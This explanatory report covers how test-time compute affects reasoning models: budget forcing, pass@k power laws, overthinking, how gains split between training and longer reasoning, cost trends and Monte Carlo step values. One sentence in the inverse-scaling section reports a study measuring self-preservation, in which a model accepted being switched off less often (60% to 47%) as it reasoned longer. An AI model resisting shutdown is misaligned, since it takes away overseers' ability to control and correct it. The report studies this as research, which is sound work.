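OpenAI did not publish o1's method, so other researchers tried to reproduce the curve. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to do it. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips. They also introduced budget forcing, which can extend the model's reasoning by adding "Wait" when it tries to stop. On AIME24, the model scored 50.0% (15 problems) when it stopped by itself and 56.7% (17 problems) with repeated extensions. Accuracy had levelled off after six extensions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

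Only the three longest points on the s1 curve used "Wait" to extend the model's reasoning past its normal stopping point. For the shorter ones, the experimenters cut the reasoning short and forced an answer. Most of the rise therefore comes from letting the model finish its reasoning. Continuing past the normal stopping point added much less, only 0.4 percentage points on 500 MATH questions.

### Why many samples produce a power law

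For repeated sampling, the pass@k formula explains the shape of the accuracy curve. On a single problem where each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This failure rate falls exponentially with k, so doubling the number of attempts squares it. When p is small, the rate is close to e^(−pk).

A benchmark with problems of varied difficulty improves much more slowly. Suppose the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

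∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

Suppose p, the chance that a single sample solves a problem, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems. Ten samples then leave about 9% of problems unsolved, a hundred leave 1%, and a thousand leave 0.1%. If every problem instead had p = 0.5, ten samples would leave only 0.1% unsolved. The average pass@1 is 0.5 in both cases, but the even spread includes problems with very low p, and these soon account for almost all the remaining failures.

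More generally, if the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small, the failure rate falls as k^(−b), which is a power law. The even spread has b = 1. A benchmark with many nearly unsolvable problems has a smaller b, and at b = 0.3, halving the failure rate takes ten times as many samples. After k samples, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k but not those with p far below it. Each tenfold increase in k reaches problems whose p is ten times smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) gave this explanation for the power laws that Brown and colleagues had observed.

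Something similar may explain the smooth curves for longer runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens rose roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that would take a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. If the tasks in a benchmark differ in length by several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in the token budget lets the model solve another group of them. The average score then climbs steadily, even though each task goes from unsolved to solved at a single point rather than improving slightly with each extra token.

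The same relationship means that a test with a capped token budget can understate what a model can do. AISI estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models could complete cybersecurity tasks about two hours long 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks about 14 hours long at the same success rate.

### From finding an answer to choosing it

The power law describes coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples. Brown and colleagues' selection methods turned little of the extra coverage from thousands of samples into accuracy, but selection has worked better with a few dozen samples from stronger models. In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) drew 32 answers per problem from six open reasoning models. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, one sample was right 60.7% of the time, a majority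 vote 75.0%, and at least one of the 32 samples 83.1%. Voting therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the possible gain over a single sample. On easier problems it achieved about half, raising accuracy from 93.8% to 96.5% when 99.1% was possible.

Models can gain much more from resubmitting answers when they are told whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A model that knows its answer is wrong can keep looking, so the feedback does more than help it select among answers.

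Verification also matters during training. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a model to use a budget of H tokens. A verifier-free method imitates n correct traces from an expert, much as s1 learned from another model's traces. A verifier-based method samples n traces from the model itself and learns from scores that show which ones are correct. In the paper's mathematical set-up, a trace scores nothing until it reaches the correct solution and one point for every token after that, so a model does best by finding the solution early.

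They prove that, for some starting models, every imitation method falls short of the best achievable reward by order H/√n in the worst case, where n is the amount of training data. A simple verifier-based method falls short by at most order H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows as √H and the second stays bounded, so the gap between them grows as √H.

The theorem assumes that the starting model's traces for the same problem vary widely in reward, because some reach the solution much sooner than others. It also assumes that the model has a reasonable chance of producing a trace somewhat better than its own average. Under these conditions, a model trained by imitation has to copy both efficient and long-winded solutions, while training on scores favours the efficient ones. Setlur and colleagues found that both conditions held for the models they examined. In their experiments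 with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage of verification grew with the token budget.

The gap is a difference in reward, which here roughly means tokens saved, and the maximum reward is about H. At H = 10,000, the square root of H is 100, or 1% of the maximum if we ignore the constants. The theorem is a reason to train on checked answers, but it doesn't imply that the gap in benchmark accuracy will keep widening, and it doesn't cover choosing among finished samples.

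### Tasks on which longer reasoning brings nothing or does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer. They then designed tasks on which accuracy would fall with longer reasoning, a pattern called inverse scaling. They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the "controlled" set-up, they asked for more or less reasoning through a token budget or an effort setting. In the "natural" set-up, they sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy at each rank.

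One task gives the model a simple counting question, such as how many fruits it has if it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it was asked to reason at length. With irrelevant Python code instead of the probability statements, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning. In the reasoning traces, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

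In another task, models predict a student's grade from facts about the student's life. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they accepted being switched off. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 went from accepting it in 60% of answers to 47%, while o3 went from 72% to 76%. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

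The tasks came from a deliberate search for failures, so they show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does. Irrelevant material seems to be a recurring cause. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural set-up on four benchmarks. Without distracting text, longer answers were less accurate on two and more accurate on the other two. With misleading documents in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all four.

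More reasoning may also have no benefit when a model cannot check its work. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested this in simulated stock trading with small models from the DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini families. Each model scored 100 US stocks on 241 trading days in 2024, and a fixed rule turned the scores into a portfolio. The information, prompts and trading rules stayed the same while the reasoning effort changed. None of the nine comparisons between the lowest setting and the next one up established a worthwhile improvement in returns after trading costs.

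In one repeated test, more reasoning lowered the DeepSeek model's return by about 0.09 percentage points a day (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16). Most of the other intervals were wide, so Chen and Wang could not rule out a benefit. Still, the result fits AISI's observation that extra compute helps most where a model can run its code or test an exploit, and little where feedback is weak.

### Why wrong answers tend to be long

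The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an inverted U in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. Many studies also report that wrong answers are longer than right ones, and some conclude that long reasoning causes mistakes. But hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, so length and errors would be correlated even if length did no harm.

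Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens on each easy problem and solves 90% of them, and spends 10,000 tokens on each hard problem and solves 20%. With equal numbers of each, its correct answers average about 3,500 tokens and its wrong answers about 9,100. Someone who saw only these averages might tell the model to stop sooner, although length had no effect on whether it solved either kind of problem.

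Across 115,200 responses studied by Park and colleagues, correct ones averaged 5,575 tokens and wrong ones 16,128. The 2% that never reached an answer averaged 31,319. Problem difficulty probably explains part of this gap. Five-sixths of the problems came from MATH, which is much easier for these models than AIME, so the correct answers come disproportionately from easy problems.

To remove this effect, researchers can compare several answers to the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) subtracts each question's average length and average accuracy before looking for a relationship. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) groups answers by how far their length is from the average correct answer to the same question. Length made little difference on easy questions, and accuracy was low at every length on the hardest ones. On questions that the model solved only some of the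 time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer. The method exaggerates this peak, because correct answers must cluster around their own average length while wrong answers can be any length. The benefits of extra compute in Snell and colleagues' study also depended on difficulty.

Comparing answers to one question leaves a second problem, because some attempts go better than others. A model that chooses a good approach finishes quickly. If it makes an early mistake, it may notice, go back and try something else, which makes the trace longer and often still ends in a wrong answer. The mistake then causes both the extra length and the wrong answer, so cutting the trace short would not help and might remove the model's only chance to recover.

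Muennighoff and colleagues sampled s1's answer to each of the 30 AIME24 problems repeatedly until the trace fell below a chosen limit, from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. The tightest limit took an average of 655 tries per problem. The model was more accurate under tighter limits, but it also became more accurate on the same problems when budget forcing allowed or required more reasoning. Problem difficulty can't explain the conflict, since both methods covered every problem. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the short samples were mostly those in which the model was on the right track from the start. In one case they examined, the model went straight to the correct approach under the tight limit and backtracked a lot under a looser one.

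The same explanation may apply to the largest effect in Gema and colleagues' study. On the fruit-counting task with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but this drop did not appear when the experimenters asked R1 for more reasoning. On logic puzzles, too, the decline was stronger and more consistent in the natural set-up. Gema and colleagues think that models explore without focus when they choose how long to reason, and that an explicit budget may restrain them. But in the natural set-up, longer answers also tend to come from attempts where the model had more trouble, so the results probably overstate the harm that length itself does. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting tasks is better evidence of harm, because it also appeared when the experimenters controlled the amount of reasoning.

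### Detecting unproductive reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. To measure this, researchers cut a trace at several points, collect forced answers at each and see how accuracy changes along the way. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) applies this to six reasoning models. Let L(k) be the number of reasoning tokens kept at cut k, P(k) the accuracy of the forced answers there, and n the end of the full trace. The best cut, k\*, is the earliest one with the highest accuracy. Two measures follow:

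overthinking ratio = (L(n) − L(k\*)) / L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k\*) − P(n).

The first is the share of reasoning that comes after the best cut, and the second is the accuracy lost by continuing. The second can never be negative, because k\* is defined as the point with the highest measured accuracy. If true accuracy were flat and the measurements varied only by chance, the highest measurement would usually come before the end, and the formula would still give a positive loss. A positive value therefore has to be checked on fresh samples before it counts as evidence that continuing lowers accuracy.

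*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses an even more generous standard, stopping each trace at the first point where the forced answer is correct. This gives higher accuracy than letting the model finish, but it requires knowing the correct answer and it counts lucky guesses. With four options, a model that made a new random guess at each of ten points would be right at least once 94% of the time. The comparison gives an upper limit on how much a stopping rule could improve accuracy.

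*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks "flip events", in which further reasoning changes whether the answer is right, and associates longer reasoning with models abandoning correct answers. As with revision, these losses have to be weighed against the wrong answers that the extra reasoning corrects. Stopping every trace early would prevent both the losses and the corrections.

Park and colleagues built a detector that uses signs of hesitation to identify likely wrong answers without an answer key. They tracked 21 different markers, including "Wait", "actually" and "perhaps", which together appeared 3.5 times per 1,000 characters in correct answers and 6.1 times in wrong ones. Their system writes 32 answers to a problem in parallel, pausing at fixed points to record any completed answers and discard the unfinished attempts with the most hesitation. It takes a vote at the end.

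The system ranks attempts at the same problem against each other, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect which attempts it drops. In 3,600 tests, each pairing one model with one problem, the result differed from a full vote in 20. It was better in 12 of those and worse in eight. Total inference compute fell by 28.8% while accuracy barely changed, so the discarded attempts had seldom decided the vote.

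### Forced length and trained length

Budget forcing avoids the problem of comparing naturally short and long traces, because the experimenter decides when reasoning ends. But when the experimenter appends "Wait" after the model has reached an answer, the resulting trace may resemble little in the model's training data. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy under this method rises at first and then becomes unstable, with repetitive text and more errors. That decline shows the limits of one way to extend a trace, and a model trained to use the extra length might do better.

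Asking a model to reason for a certain length can also fail because the model doesn't keep to that length. Muennighoff and colleagues found that s1 could not reliably keep to a token limit in its prompt, because it could not count its tokens. When they specified a number of steps instead, it wrote many short steps or a few long ones, so the total length stayed about the same. Gema and colleagues found only a modest positive relationship between the requested budget and the length of the trace.

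*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, by Raschka, explains that models trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers usually write more tokens even without being told to, and that effort settings then adjust the length further. An effort curve such as Astra's uses the same questions at every setting, so differences in question difficulty don't confound the comparison. It still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a setting may also change how the model plans, checks its work or uses tools.

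*Budget Internalization* (2026) shows that training can also limit how much a model gains from reasoning for longer. It tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, after reinforcement learning with a fixed budget of about 4,000 tokens. This training improved accuracy within the budget but reduced the gains from exceeding it. The experimenters then removed the model's final answer, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times and with as many as 64,000 tokens in total. On mathematics, science and coding tests, the model wrote more but did not recover the lost gains.

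## How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning and how much from training?

In the best-studied case, most of a reasoning model's advantage over its predecessor appeared only when it reasoned at length. But the predecessor might have gained nothing from the same number of tokens, so longer reasoning may not account for most of the gain. Of two 2025 analyses of the same Anthropic models, one attributed about half of the gain to longer reasoning, and the other attributed between 63% and 92%. They used different units and separated the effects of training and length differently. Neither had the measurement needed to show how much the two causes depend on each other.

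### An even split, measured in training compute

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated how many times as much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning version. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They called this ratio the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for one family of models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute the ordinary model used. If the ordinary model used 10^25 operations and its reasoning version scores what the curve predicts for 10^26, the CEG is 10.

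On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, o1 had a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o. Other pairs of models and two mathematics benchmarks gave broadly similar results, with a central estimate of around 10 and a lot of spread. Ho and Berg think developers got this gain with less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models took.

These figures combine the effects of training and longer reasoning. To separate them, Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with its "extended thinking" on or off. They assumed Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Under that assumption, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off comes from training, and the further gain from turning thinking on comes from extra test-time compute. Each contributed about half of the total gain. CEGs multiply, so half of a tenfold gain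 is a factor of about 3.2.

Turning thinking on multiplied 3.7 Sonnet's output by 10 to 20, but even with thinking off it wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. The half of the gain credited to training therefore includes some effect of longer reasoning. Ho and Berg describe their estimates as highly uncertain, for reasons that include this one, scarce data, and the possible leak of test questions into the training data. The result also depends on the benchmark. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, the CEG was four times as high on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, and on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary ones.

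### Ord's split, measured in percentage points

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, included token counts in the calculation in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). Using Epoch AI's data on the same two models, he plotted the trained model's accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a line through the points. He extended the line to the number of tokens the base model used and measured how far below it the base model lay. That gap is the "RL boost", the part of the gain that comes from reinforcement learning without any extra tokens. He attributed the rest to inference scaling, his term for using more test-time compute.

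In symbols, let B(s) be the base model's accuracy with short reasoning, T(s) the trained model's accuracy at the same length, and T(l) its accuracy with long reasoning. Then

T(l) − B(s) = [T(s) − B(s)] + [T(l) − T(s)],

where the first bracket is the RL boost and the second is inference scaling.

| Benchmark | Total gain (points) | RL boost | Inference scaling | Share from inference scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
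| MATH level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Like Ho and Berg, Ord assumed that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base model for 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic started from a better model, the boost attributed to reinforcement learning includes that model's improvements. The true effect of reinforcement learning at a fixed length would then be even smaller, which would strengthen his conclusion.

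The extended line is a weaker point because the base model wrote fewer tokens than the trained model did even with thinking off, so T(s) is extrapolated to a length at which the trained model has no data. This matters most on the mock AIME, where the base model scored near zero. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so a realistic curve would flatten out there, making both T(s) and the RL boost larger. Ord acknowledges this, but reports that the RL boost is still substantially smaller than the inference-scaling part whichever S-shaped curve he uses.

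Much of the disagreement with Ho and Berg comes from the extra tokens that 3.7 Sonnet writes with thinking off. On MATH level 5, Ord's 28 points came from using up to 30 times as many tokens, or about 5.7 points per doubling. At that rate, two to three times as many tokens are worth about 6 to 9 points. Ho and Berg's method counts those points as training, while Ord's counts them as inference scaling. Counting them as training would raise training's share on this benchmark from 18% to between 34% and 44%, not far from half. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the units, because a given share of the CEG need not equal the same share of the percentage points.

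### Why the order of counting matters

Ord's calculation adds training first and length second. With two models and two lengths there are four combinations, and the data cover only three of them. For MATH level 5, measured in points above the base model's short answers, they are:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | not measured |
| Trained model | 6 | 34 |

Ord counts training first and longer reasoning second (down the left column, then across the bottom row), so training accounts for 6 points and length for 28. The reverse order (across the top row, then down the right column) is just as legitimate. If long reasoning alone adds x points to the base model, then in this order length accounts for x points and training for 34 − x.

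Suppose that long reasoning adds nothing to the base model, perhaps because it repeats itself or never notices its mistakes. Then x is zero, and training gets all 34 points. So the same data can give length 82% of the credit or none of it. A common compromise, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is to average the two orders:

- tokens: (28 + 0) / 2 = 14 points
- training: (6 + 34) / 2 = 20 points.

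On the same assumption, averaging gives tokens 7.5 of the 24 points on GPQA Diamond and 22.5 of the 49 on the mock AIME, so training would get more of the credit on all three benchmarks. For any other value of x, the tokens' share on MATH is (28 + x)/2. This is more than half of the credit only if x is above 6, which would mean that long reasoning helps the base model more than training helps short answers. The thresholds are 9 points on GPQA Diamond and 4 on the mock AIME. All three are fairly low, so Ord's conclusion could still hold under averaging even if the base model used long reasoning quite badly. On MATH, the order would stop mattering only if x were 28.

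Ord's explanation suggests that x is well below 28. He says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use much longer reasoning productively, which implies that the base model could not do so as well. Similarly, Snell and colleagues had to train their model before it could improve its own answers by revising them. But x also depends on how the base model uses the tokens. A majority vote over thirty separate attempts might well raise its accuracy even if one trace thirty times as long would not.

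Other evidence also suggests that the effects of training and tokens don't simply add up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) grouped benchmark results by training compute and tokens used, and could begin to trace L-shaped curves joining combinations with equal scores. In the bend of the L, a model can make up for less training with more tokens. On one test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 operations needed about ten times as many tokens for the same score as models with ten times the training compute. Along the arms of the L, more of one does little without more of the other, so there is no single way to divide the gain between them there.

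Measuring the gain from training first and then the gain from longer reasoning, as Ord does, is still right for some purposes. He wanted to separate the gains a company pays for once from those it pays for with every question. A customer who runs the trained model at the old reasoning length gets 6 of the 34 points gained on MATH, and the other 28 require up to 30 times as many tokens per question. This is true however well the base model would have done with longer reasoning. The 82% (28 of 34 points) is therefore the share of the gain that adds to running costs. People who quote it as the share that longer reasoning caused are making a different claim, which can't be checked without the base model's missing score at the longer length. Ord notes that staff at the leading AI companies could easily do this kind of analysis.

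### What further training adds

These splits concern the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, looked at what happens as developers add more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of accuracy against training compute beside the one for test-time compute. Both horizontal axes span a factor of about 100. Over that range, test-time compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that matching the first gain through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. (His rounded readings give something closer to 4,000, but the estimate is rough either way.)

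He found a similar pattern in later models. By his account, o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. On GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. So further training improved the models at a fixed reasoning length by about as much as tripling the tokens would have. This was worthwhile while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute, because a tenfold increase might raise the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pre-training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

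Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but doubts the factor of 10,000. The slopes were estimated from a handful of points on a chart with no numbers on its compute axes. Better algorithms can also change the slope a great deal. In one study, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at much smaller scales. Models also usually write more as this kind of training proceeds, so some of the rise in the training curve probably comes from longer reasoning rather than from training alone.

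### Larger tasks need more tokens

Token counts for AI agents raise a separate problem, because newer agents attempt bigger tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart that relates spending to the length of software tasks an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. He divided the cost by that length to get an hourly rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but about $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, roughly the same as a human engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of about an hour and a half.

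Ord took this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising exponentially, and that unsustainable spending explained part of their progress. He also warned that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on o1 and might be several times too high. His method may also overstate hourly costs because the budget has to cover the most expensive tasks that help an agent reach its limit, and some of those are much longer than the limit itself. Dividing that budget by the limit inflates the hourly rate.

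Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research, February 2026) replies to Ord's general argument. Greenblatt argues that rising costs mean little until they are compared with what a person would charge for the same work. Suppose an agent completes a one-hour task for $6 and its successor completes a four-hour task for $24. The successor uses four times the compute, but if a person charges $120 an hour, both agents cost 5% of the human price. Greenblatt would not call that inference scaling, because the successor does more work at the same efficiency. If the successor needed $240 for the four-hour task, it would cost half the human price, and some of its progress would have come from spending more relative to that price.

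Greenblatt expects an agent's costs to rise roughly in line with task length up to some point, beyond which extra compute brings much less. AISI's finding that tokens increase with human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0 fits this roughly proportional rise. In his view, a better model extends the range in which cost and task length rise together. He suspected that most progress during 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use made-up data to illustrate the idea, so his reply shows how to test Ord's claim about agents but doesn't refute it.

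This objection is weaker against Ord's split for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models answered the same questions from MATH, GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME, so the human effort needed to answer them was also the same. If the price per token stays constant, using 30 times as many tokens makes the cost 30 times higher relative to the human cost. This is inference scaling by Greenblatt's definition, though a few thousand tokens may still cost far less than a mathematician's time.

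### Gains at a fixed cost

If longer reasoning were the only source of progress, scores would stop improving once spending per question was held constant. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tested this with prices and benchmark results from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the estimate with the cost of running the benchmark as a second variable. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. They measured progress in log-odds, so their results convert into a yearly multiplier on the odds of a correct answer:

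| Benchmark | Cost allowed to rise | Cost held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| AIME (mock) | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Holding cost fixed cut the estimated rate of progress, measured in log-odds, by about half on GPQA Diamond, but only by 15% on the mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure comes from 13 data points and is very uncertain. When the GPQA sample was limited to the seven models that set new records, controlling for cost made no difference to the estimate, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of date from the effect of price.

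The result for AIME and Ord's result can both be right, even though he attributed 92% of the gain on a mock AIME to extra tokens. Ord compared one model with its successor at a single moment, while Gundlach and colleagues followed the market for a year and a half, long enough for newer models to deliver the same reasoning more cheaply. They estimate that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

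Later data show costs falling even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the quality-adjusted list price per token fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year, and could not establish any fall in the cost per completed task. But Zhu's task costs can't be used to test the 13-fold figure, because they rely on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

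Cost is an imperfect measure of how much a model reasons. A fixed budget buys more tokens when chips improve or companies cut their margins, but neither makes the model better at reasoning. Token counts are more direct evidence. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million to reach a similar score in December. That is nearly nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third.

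The models of late 2026 also improved without longer reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of coding tasks at about the same cost, using a third of the tokens. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the general Intelligence Index at a 20% lower price per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model also uses fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. These gains must have come from something other than longer reasoning, but public data aren't enough to tell how much came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pre-training or other changes.

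A model can reason for longer and still cost less per task. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that it scored four points higher and cost 31% less per task. GPT-6.2 Sol matches the original GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of that saving comes from cheaper tokens, since its list price per token is a fifth of Astra's, which alone would cut the cost to 20%.

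Developers can also use long reasoning as training data. In distillation, a large model writes high-quality reasoning traces and a smaller model learns to imitate them. The developer pays for the long traces once, and the smaller model then gives better answers at a lower cost. In a comparison like Ord's, that improvement would count as a gain from training, although it came from another model's test-time compute.

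## How do Monte Carlo rollouts put a value on a reasoning step?

Monte Carlo rollouts estimate the value of a reasoning step by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Nobody has to read the trace or judge the step. But a few rollouts give only a rough estimate, and running enough for a good estimate can use thousands of times as many tokens as the original trace.

The procedure runs as follows:

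1. Split the trace into steps, for example at every line break.
2. Form the prefixes: the question alone, the question plus the first step, the question plus the first two steps, and so on.
3. From each prefix, sample n continuations, each running to a final answer.
4. Grade each final answer as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
5. Take the share of correct answers as the value of the prefix, and subtract the value before each step from the value after it.

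Grading requires a known answer, so the method suits mathematics and tested code better than open-ended questions.

### Value and advantage

Du and colleagues define these quantities in the notation of reinforcement learning. Let s be a prefix, a the next step, and π the policy that writes the rollouts. Let r equal 1 if the finished trace reaches the chosen outcome and 0 otherwise. The value of the prefix is the expected reward,

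V(s) = E[r | s], with continuations drawn from π,

which is simply the probability that a continuation from s succeeds. If k of n rollouts succeed, the estimate is k/n. The advantage of a step is

A(s, a) = V(s + a) − V(s),

where s + a is the prefix with the step added. Textbooks usually write the first term as Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. For a robot, Q(s, a) averages over several possible results of the same action. In text, adding a given step to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, describe this as a deterministic decision process. The value after one step is therefore also the value before the next, and one set of rollouts serves for both.

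The advantages in a trace have a fixed total. Let s₀ be the question, s₁ the prefix after the first step, and s_T the finished trace. Then

A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T = [V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})] = r − V(s₀).

When the advantages of all the steps in a trace are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value minus the first. The last value is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, because the trace already contains its answer. If a model solves a question 30% of the time, the advantages add up to 0.7 in any correct trace and −0.3 in any wrong one. No step gets credit for the initial 0.3. On a question the model nearly always gets right, the advantages in a correct trace add up to almost zero, however long the trace is.

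Advantages also average to zero across the steps the model might write at a given point, weighted by their probability, because V(s) is the average of the values that follow. The advantage therefore compares a step with what the model would typically have written there. Even an essential step has an advantage of zero if the model writes it every time.

In most of their analysis, Du and colleagues count a rollout as a success if it reaches the same answer as the original trace, even if that answer is wrong. When the original answer is wrong, this measure identifies the steps that led the model to that particular mistake, whereas measuring correctness identifies the steps that made a correct answer less likely.

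### A four-step example

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. The correct answer is 47. The table shows a correct trace with made-up results for 20 rollouts from each prefix.

| Prefix ends with | Correct rollouts | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | – |
| Step 1: there are 33 multiples of 3 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
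| Step 2: there are 20 multiples of 5 | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Step 3: 6 numbers are multiples of both, so subtract 6 | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | +0.55 |
| Step 4: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The advantages add up to 0.50, which is the outcome (1) minus the starting value (0.50). Step 3's advantage is larger than this total because the step avoids the usual mistake of counting the multiples of 15 twice. The solution needs steps 1 and 2 just as much, but the model would have written something like them anyway.

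Step 2 is true but still has a negative advantage, possibly because having the two totals side by side makes the model more likely to add them immediately. Li and Li prove that each correct step raises the value and each wrong step lowers it, but only for an ideal policy that nearly always follows a correct step with another correct one. The actual model may be less reliable.

Suppose step 3 had instead been "so the total is 33 + 20 = 53", and one rollout in 20 corrected the double counting. The value would fall from 0.40 to 0.05, and then to 0 when the model gave 53 as its answer. The four advantages would be 0, −0.10, −0.35 and −0.05, adding up to −0.50.

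### From reinforcement learning to Math-Shepherd

Reinforcement learning researchers had long used this calculation under the name Monte Carlo policy evaluation. To estimate how good a state is under a policy, they run the policy from that state to the end many times and average the rewards. They only need to be able to keep running the policy, not to know the rules by which the environment responds. The main alternative, temporal-difference learning, adjusts the estimate for one state towards the estimate for the next, without waiting for the final result. Game-playing programs have used the Monte Carlo method to judge board positions, playing each one to the end many times and counting the wins.

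The method is easier to apply to language models than to robots, because an experimenter can restore any of a model's earlier states exactly by pasting in the text up to that point.

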